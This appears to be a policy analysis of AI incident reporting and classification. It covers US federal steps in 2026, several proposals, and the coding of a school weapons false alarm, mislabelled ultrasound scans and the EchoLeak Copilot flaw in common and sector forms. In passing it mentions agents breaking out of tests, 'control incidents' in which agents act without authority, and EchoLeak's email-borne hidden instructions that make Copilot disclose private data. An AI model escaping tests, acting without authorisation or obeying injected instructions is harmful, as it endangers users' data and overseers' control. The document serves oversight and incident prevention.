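NHTSA's order on crashes of automated vehicles only has to deal with cars, so the regulator can ask questions specific to driving. The form covers the vehicle, the version of its driving system, its speed, the weather and lighting, what it hit, how each party was moving beforehand, and the worst injury. It has no list of causes, but because every company answers the same questions, analysts can compare the circumstances of crashes and see, for example, how often another driver hits an automated car from behind.

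If the car's crashes clustered after dark, the lighting field might expose the faulty image model. A form for all sectors probably wouldn't include a lighting field. But companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the written account, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Outsiders may therefore see that two crashes happened at night but not know whether the cars were running the same software.

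An amendment in June 2025 relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They can also leave out minor crashes of automated vehicles if the property damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000. The new threshold may explain some of the fall in self-driving cars' crash rate that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025. A change in reporting requirements can make figures from different years as hard to compare as a change in categories can.

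### Federal steps since September 2026

Fischer and Presta say that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test. In early September 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration's new AI framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release. Later that month, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks, according to CyberScoop's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026).

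In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI (which the administration calls "super intelligence"), told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system through which labs warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its meeting.

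The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary guidance that defines a control incident. It distinguishes control incidents, whose source is an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, whose target is a computer system or its information. The Hugging Face breach appears to be both, so OpenAI could correctly record it as a control incident and Hugging Face as a cybersecurity incident.

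This definition works in any sector. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical machinery or make financial transactions without authority. But applying it requires a judgement about cause, because an action counts only if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. If an agent deletes a hospital's files, the hospital may need weeks to rule out an attacker. An EU authority could classify the damage much sooner, because the EU definition depends on the harm.

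The agencies ask each organisation to set its own severity scores, and leave common scores for future work. Companies could therefore agree on what a control incident is and still produce severity scores that can't be compared. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and clearer responsibilities among the next steps, but not a common classification.

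Calls for a federal duty to disclose have not yet produced a rule. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026), relaying Reuters, says that on 12 November the task force discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents but adopted no rule or new legal protection. Members also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats is due to lapse on 11 December. That protection matters because, as Hoefer observes, a candid report can also help someone suing the company.

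### Which proposals need common categories?

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose a central framework that sets minimum requirements for every sector. It would combine mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports on incidents the mandatory rules don't cover, and reports from the public. All sectors would disclose a standard set of information, with room for sector-specific needs, and use an authoritative classification of harm. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents. Frase also sits on the board of the organisation that oversees the AI Incident Database.

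This proposal needs a common record format and common harm codes, but much less agreement on causes, which its investigators could describe in detail. Dixon and Frase's main evidence comes from American health care, where states adopted a national list of serious events in different ways, which made national totals hard to compile. That is a good argument for consistency, but those states already had a common list and lacked an obligation to use it in the same way.

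Dixon and Frase also say that inconsistent data is "meaningless", which is too strong. Such data may be useless for national statistics, but one good account of an accident can still help someone prevent the next one, as aviation's confidential reports show.

GovAI mostly proposes duties rather than categories. Mandatory reporting would cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix failures and share what they learned. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases, and a pilot scheme would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The EU requires neither independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons.

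Most of GovAI's proposals could work without a shared taxonomy. Regulators would need a common threshold for "sufficiently serious", and a field identifying the agent involved would help make attribution more reliable, as GovAI recommends. Shared cause codes would mainly help later, when engineers at one company wanted to search other companies' lessons. For an event like the Hugging Face breach, GovAI's proposals seem more useful than a better taxonomy, because the main gaps were in who had to report and who had to investigate.

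The proposal from Gomez and colleagues requires more agreement on categories. It sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident calls for international coordination, including severity, whether the incident crosses borders and whether the damage is irreversible. A few events, such as the theft of a model's weights, would trigger escalation before anyone had confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues deliberately left sector out of the criteria because they think equally severe incidents deserve the same response in any sector.

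Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. They judged that five warranted escalation and two an alert, and discarded the other three. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events, and worst on harms that build up from many small ones. One such harm came from Grok, xAI's chatbot, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but they rated the whole pattern 4 or 5.

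The test doesn't show that the severity scale is ready for use. Gomez and colleagues say that the deepfakes escalated at the severity step, which requires a score of at least 4, but also that they didn't reach 4 in any single harm category under the scale's written descriptions. The assessors seem to have gone beyond the scale to reach a sensible answer. Another team might not have done the same, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that others could judge the cases differently.

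Some harms also have no clear start from which to count a reporting deadline. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed warning signs of serious mental illness. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal rises in such figures, much as banks track fraud losses against a normal level. This would require common harm categories, because OpenAI's warning signs and the "disempowerment potential" that Anthropic measures overlap but differ.

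The proposal by Gomez and colleagues also needs some agreement on causes. One criterion groups incidents that share a root cause, so that several small ones can count as one large one. EU banking rules already require a firm to combine related IT incidents in this way, but a firm can see all of its own systems. If a clinic, a carmaker and a bank all bought the same faulty image model, nobody could see the systems of all three. The proposal also sorts root causes only into technical, capability and contextual ones, which is too coarse to show that the three cases share a cause.

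## Three AI failures recorded in a common form and in sector forms

Reporting laws mostly leave open which categories a report should use, so the form's designer has to choose them. ETSI's common container is one such form. It can be tested on three documented failures: a false weapons alarm at a school, wrong labels on ultrasound scans, and a security flaw in an office assistant.

### What happened

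On 20 October 2025 a camera system called Omnilert flagged a student at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, as possibly carrying a gun. Safety staff are supposed to check each alert before anyone calls the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert sent the alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Three safety officials reviewed it and cancelled it.
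- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police pointed guns at the student, handcuffed him and searched him. They found a bag of Doritos, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet.

Maryland's inspector general for education later investigated. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture, which could cause a user to overlook the message cancelling the alert. The Banner reports that the principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police. The company blamed the software's mistake on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general blamed the position, angle and movement of the student's hand.

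The ultrasound case is much less well documented. In June 2025 the FDA received a report that Sonio Detect, which labels images of fetuses, was assigning structures to the wrong body parts. The report didn't say that any patient was harmed, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation. Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio Detect, replied that the report didn't indicate a safety issue. Sonio Detect is a reading aid, and users can override its labels during or after the exam, according to a copy of its clearance summary on Innolitics.

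The third case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. CISA had recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in June 2025 (GCVE, 2025). The GCVE record also lists Copilot as an "exclusively hosted service", meaning it runs on Microsoft's servers. Customers therefore had no update to install, so the CVE number was less useful to them than Log4j's had been.

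### The common form

The table shows the three events in ETSI's 30 fields. An asterisk marks a required field. The category choices are illustrative, and nobody involved in the events has published them.

| Field | School alarm | Ultrasound labels | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format version* | 1.0.0 | 1.0.0 | 1.0.0 |
| Title* | Student wrongly flagged as armed | Fetal structures mislabelled | Copilot could disclose data |
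| Description* | Staff cancelled the alert, but police still came | Software allegedly named the wrong body parts | Email could make Copilot reveal private data |
| AI system's relationship to incident* | Contributing factor; overreliance and intentional misuse; human error | Direct cause (alleged) | Direct cause; overreliance and intentional misuse |
| Submitter* | School system, as user | Unnamed | Microsoft, as developer |
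| Date first occurred | 20 October 2025 | Blank | Blank |
| Country | United States | Blank | Blank |
| Supporting material* | Official timeline | FDA report | CVE record |
| AI product and version | Omnilert, no version | Sonio Detect, no version | Microsoft 365 Copilot, no version |
| Developer or deployer | Omnilert; school system | Sonio | Microsoft |
| Severity* | Incident | Hazard | Hazard |
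| Harm type* | Psychological; human or fundamental rights | Physical | Human or fundamental rights |
| Consequence of harm | Student in therapy | Blank | Blank |
| Unintended or wrongful use | Yes, staff acted on a cancelled alert | Blank | Yes, possible attack |
| Parties affected | Children | Patients | Business |
| Human rights impact | Yes, detention | Blank | Yes, possible loss of privacy |
| Principles affected | Robustness, safety, human rights | Robustness, safety | Privacy, digital security |
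| Industry | Education | Health | Blank |
| Business function | School security | Prenatal care | ICT management and information security |
| Critical infrastructure | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Breadth of deployment | Narrow | Blank | Widespread |
| Link to training data | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Link to AI model | Yes, false detection | Yes, allegedly faulty algorithm | Yes, hidden instructions affected output |
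| Usage rights | Fee-based | Blank | Fee-based |
| Several AI systems | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| AI task | Recognition/object detection | Recognition/object detection | Interaction support/chatbots |
| Autonomy | Low (human-in-the-loop) | None (human support) | High (human-out-of-the-loop) |
| Action taken | Prevention (retraining) | Blank | Remediation |
| Steps to reproduce | Blank | Blank | Blank |
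| Additional information | Family disputes the finding of no bias | Users can override labels | CVE-2025-32711 |

The form can hold all three events, which supports the claim that sectors can share a record format. But some entries are awkward. "Harm type" is required even for a hazard, so the ultrasound record has to include a harm that nobody reported. "None reported" would be more accurate. ETSI's text allows free-text answers in this field, but its machine-readable template lists only the fixed categories. EchoLeak's CVE number has to go under "additional information".

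None of the product entries includes a version. The FDA cleared version 3 of Sonio Detect in March 2026, nine months after the report, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification*. A hospital reading the ultrasound record couldn't tell whether the alleged fault affected the version it was using.

Severity is also debatable. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 ("critical"), while NIST gave it 7.5 ("high"). They disagreed about whether an attacker could alter data and about scope, which also divided the scorers Wunder and colleagues studied. Changing only NIST's answer on scope would raise its score from 7.5 to 8.6. A coder who relied on Microsoft's score might reasonably choose "serious hazard" instead of "hazard", and a search for "hazard" would then no longer return both EchoLeak and the ultrasound report.

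### The sector codes

The next table codes the same events in more specialised schemes and separates published codes from illustrative ones.

| Event and scheme | Code | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, IMDRF device problem | Incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result | Illustrative |
| Ultrasound, IMDRF component | Computer software | Illustrative |
| Ultrasound, IMDRF clinical signs and health impact | Insufficient information | Illustrative |
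| Ultrasound, IMDRF investigation, findings and conclusion | Missing or pending information | Illustrative |
| EchoLeak, CWE | CWE-77, command injection | Published, later replaced |
| EchoLeak, CWE | CWE-74, injection | Published, current |
| EchoLeak, CWE | CWE-1427, prompt injection | Illustrative |
| School, HFACS unsafe act | Skill-based error or decision error | Illustrative |
| School, HFACS preconditions | Technological environment; communication, coordination and planning | Illustrative |
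| School, HFACS supervision | Inadequate supervision | Illustrative |
| School, HFACS organization | Operational process | Illustrative |
| School, Jiao and colleagues' harm codes | Loss of rights and freedoms; erosion of due process | Published |
| School, Jiao and colleagues' failure mode | General robustness and reliability failure | Published |

For the ultrasound report, the IMDRF finding code "Missing or pending information" is more accurate than the code for an AI training or validation problem, although it is less informative to an engineer. The reporter called the algorithm faulty, but that doesn't show whether the cause was the training data, an ordinary software bug or a poor scan.

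A cause code can change after it is published, as EchoLeak's did. The change log on yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records the switch from CWE-77 to the broader CWE-74 in February 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, still has the old code. GCVE lists another Copilot flaw that could disclose information, CVE-2025-53774, under CWE-77. An exact search for either code now finds only one of the two flaws, but a search for CWE-74 and all its subtypes would find both.

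CWE-1427 seems more informative than either published code because it identifies the input to a language model as the problem. It would also connect EchoLeak with the GitLab flaw, another case of prompt injection. That connection would help a hospital or bank using a similar assistant.

The school alarm is harder to code because several things went wrong. The principal missed the cancellation, which looks like a skill-based error, and reported the alert before confirming it with the safety office, which looks like a decision error. A violation is less plausible because the principal had tried to contact safety staff.

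The preconditions are clearer. How the phone displayed the alert belongs under the technological environment, and the cancellation not reaching the principal in time belongs under communication. But Omnilert's false detection also has to go under the technological environment, so one code covers both the AI's mistake and an easily missed text message.

The supervision and organization codes are more tentative. According to The Banner, the inspector general found that staff had received no individual training and that the school system had no attendance logs to confirm its account of group training. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them from the police department. The inspector general recommended reviewing the number of recipients, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. These recommendations match the HFACS codes quite well, but the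 investigation had already identified the problems, so the match doesn't show that HFACS would have found them.

### What a search would find

In ten of the common form's 30 fields, at least two of the three events share a category or ticked box. The table shows what someone in another sector could learn from each match and whether the match could suggest the wrong remedy.

| Shared entry | Events joined | Useful lesson? | Could it suggest the wrong remedy? |
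|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0.0 | All three | No | No |
| Direct cause | Ultrasound, EchoLeak | Little | Yes, better image labels won't stop hidden commands |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | School, EchoLeak | No | Yes, staff training won't secure Copilot |
| Hazard | Ultrasound, EchoLeak | Little, neither has documented harm | No, it suggests no particular remedy |
| Human or fundamental rights harm | School, EchoLeak | Little | Yes, data protection won't prevent a wrongful detention |
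| Unintended or wrongful use | School, EchoLeak | No | Yes, one involves a mistake and the other an attack |
| Human rights impact | School, EchoLeak | Little | Yes, for the same reason as rights harm |
| Robustness and safety | School, ultrasound | Some, both may involve unreliable recognition | Yes, a better model won't deliver a cancellation |
| Link to AI model | All three | Little | Yes, if readers assume the model is the only thing to fix |
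| Fee-based | School, EchoLeak | No | No |
| Recognition/object detection | School, ultrasound | Yes, test how software handles unclear images | Yes, if it distracts from how people handle alerts |

The table has 11 rows because the field for the AI system's relationship to the incident produces two different matches.

The other 20 fields produce no reliable match:

- Nine have different categories or are filled in for only some of the events: submitter, date, country, parties affected, industry, business function, breadth of deployment, autonomy and action taken.
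- Seven contain free text or names, so a match depends on the reporters' wording: title, description, supporting material, product, developer, consequence of harm and additional information.
- Four are blank for all three events: critical infrastructure, training data, several AI systems and steps to reproduce. Matching blanks would teach a reader nothing.

The date could also produce a false match if coders entered when an incident was reported instead of when it happened. A search for June 2025 would then return both the ultrasound software and EchoLeak.

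Searching by AI task produces the best match. Omnilert and Sonio Detect both identify things in images, and both allegedly made errors. A hospital could read about the school and decide to test its own software on images with poor lighting or partly hidden objects. But the company and the inspector general disagree about, among other things, whether lighting mattered, so the hospital would need to read both explanations. The same search would also return the faulty image model, which is helpful, and every other recognition system in the database.

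The three events were chosen because they differ, so they can show how a category misleads but not how often it does. The entries also reflect one reading of each event. A fairer test would use a random sample, ask several people to code it independently, and have specialists judge whether the matches helped them.

### A human check that worked

A missing human check seems worth searching for in every sector. Jiao and colleagues list "no human confirmation step before an armed response" as a contributing failure in the school case. EchoLeak required no action by the user, so a search for missing human checks would return both cases. Someone designing a hospital assistant could reasonably conclude from them that a person should approve any transfer of private data.

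The school, however, already had a human check, and three people had correctly rejected the alert within two minutes, so "add a human check" would be the wrong lesson. Jiao and colleagues' description is defensible only in the narrower sense that nobody stopped the principal's later report before armed police arrived. It would be more useful to have a cancellation replace the original alert on every recipient's screen.

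The common form's autonomy field correctly records that the school system had a human in the loop, but not what happened to that person's decision. A better field could offer the answers "no check" (for EchoLeak), "check missed the error", "check caught the error but someone acted anyway" (for the school case) and "unknown" (for the ultrasound report). A hospital investigating a corrected test result that never reached the ward could then find the school case.

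Such a field would often be marked "unknown", as the agent registry's entries for safeguards already are. The answer for the school is known only because officials published a timeline and a state investigator interviewed the people involved.

The sector codes wouldn't link any of the three events, because each event is in a different scheme. They also vary in how useful they are for finding related cases within a sector. The FDA classes the later version of Sonio Detect under several product codes, at least one of which also covers ultrasound machines. *Post-Market Surveillance*, a tool that uses FDA data, lists 1,002 events for that code, including 577 involving poor-quality images and 77 involving sharp edges. Wrong labels are not among the 15 most common problems it lists. Starting from a list of AI products is also of limited help. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports on such products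 from 2021 to October 2025, but only about 8% mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

HFACS classifies the school alarm better, even though it has no code specifically for AI. Its category for communication, coordination and planning already covers problems in heart surgery, where a message can also fail to reach the person who needs it. A school safety officer might learn more from one of those surgical cases than from another case of an image detector's error.
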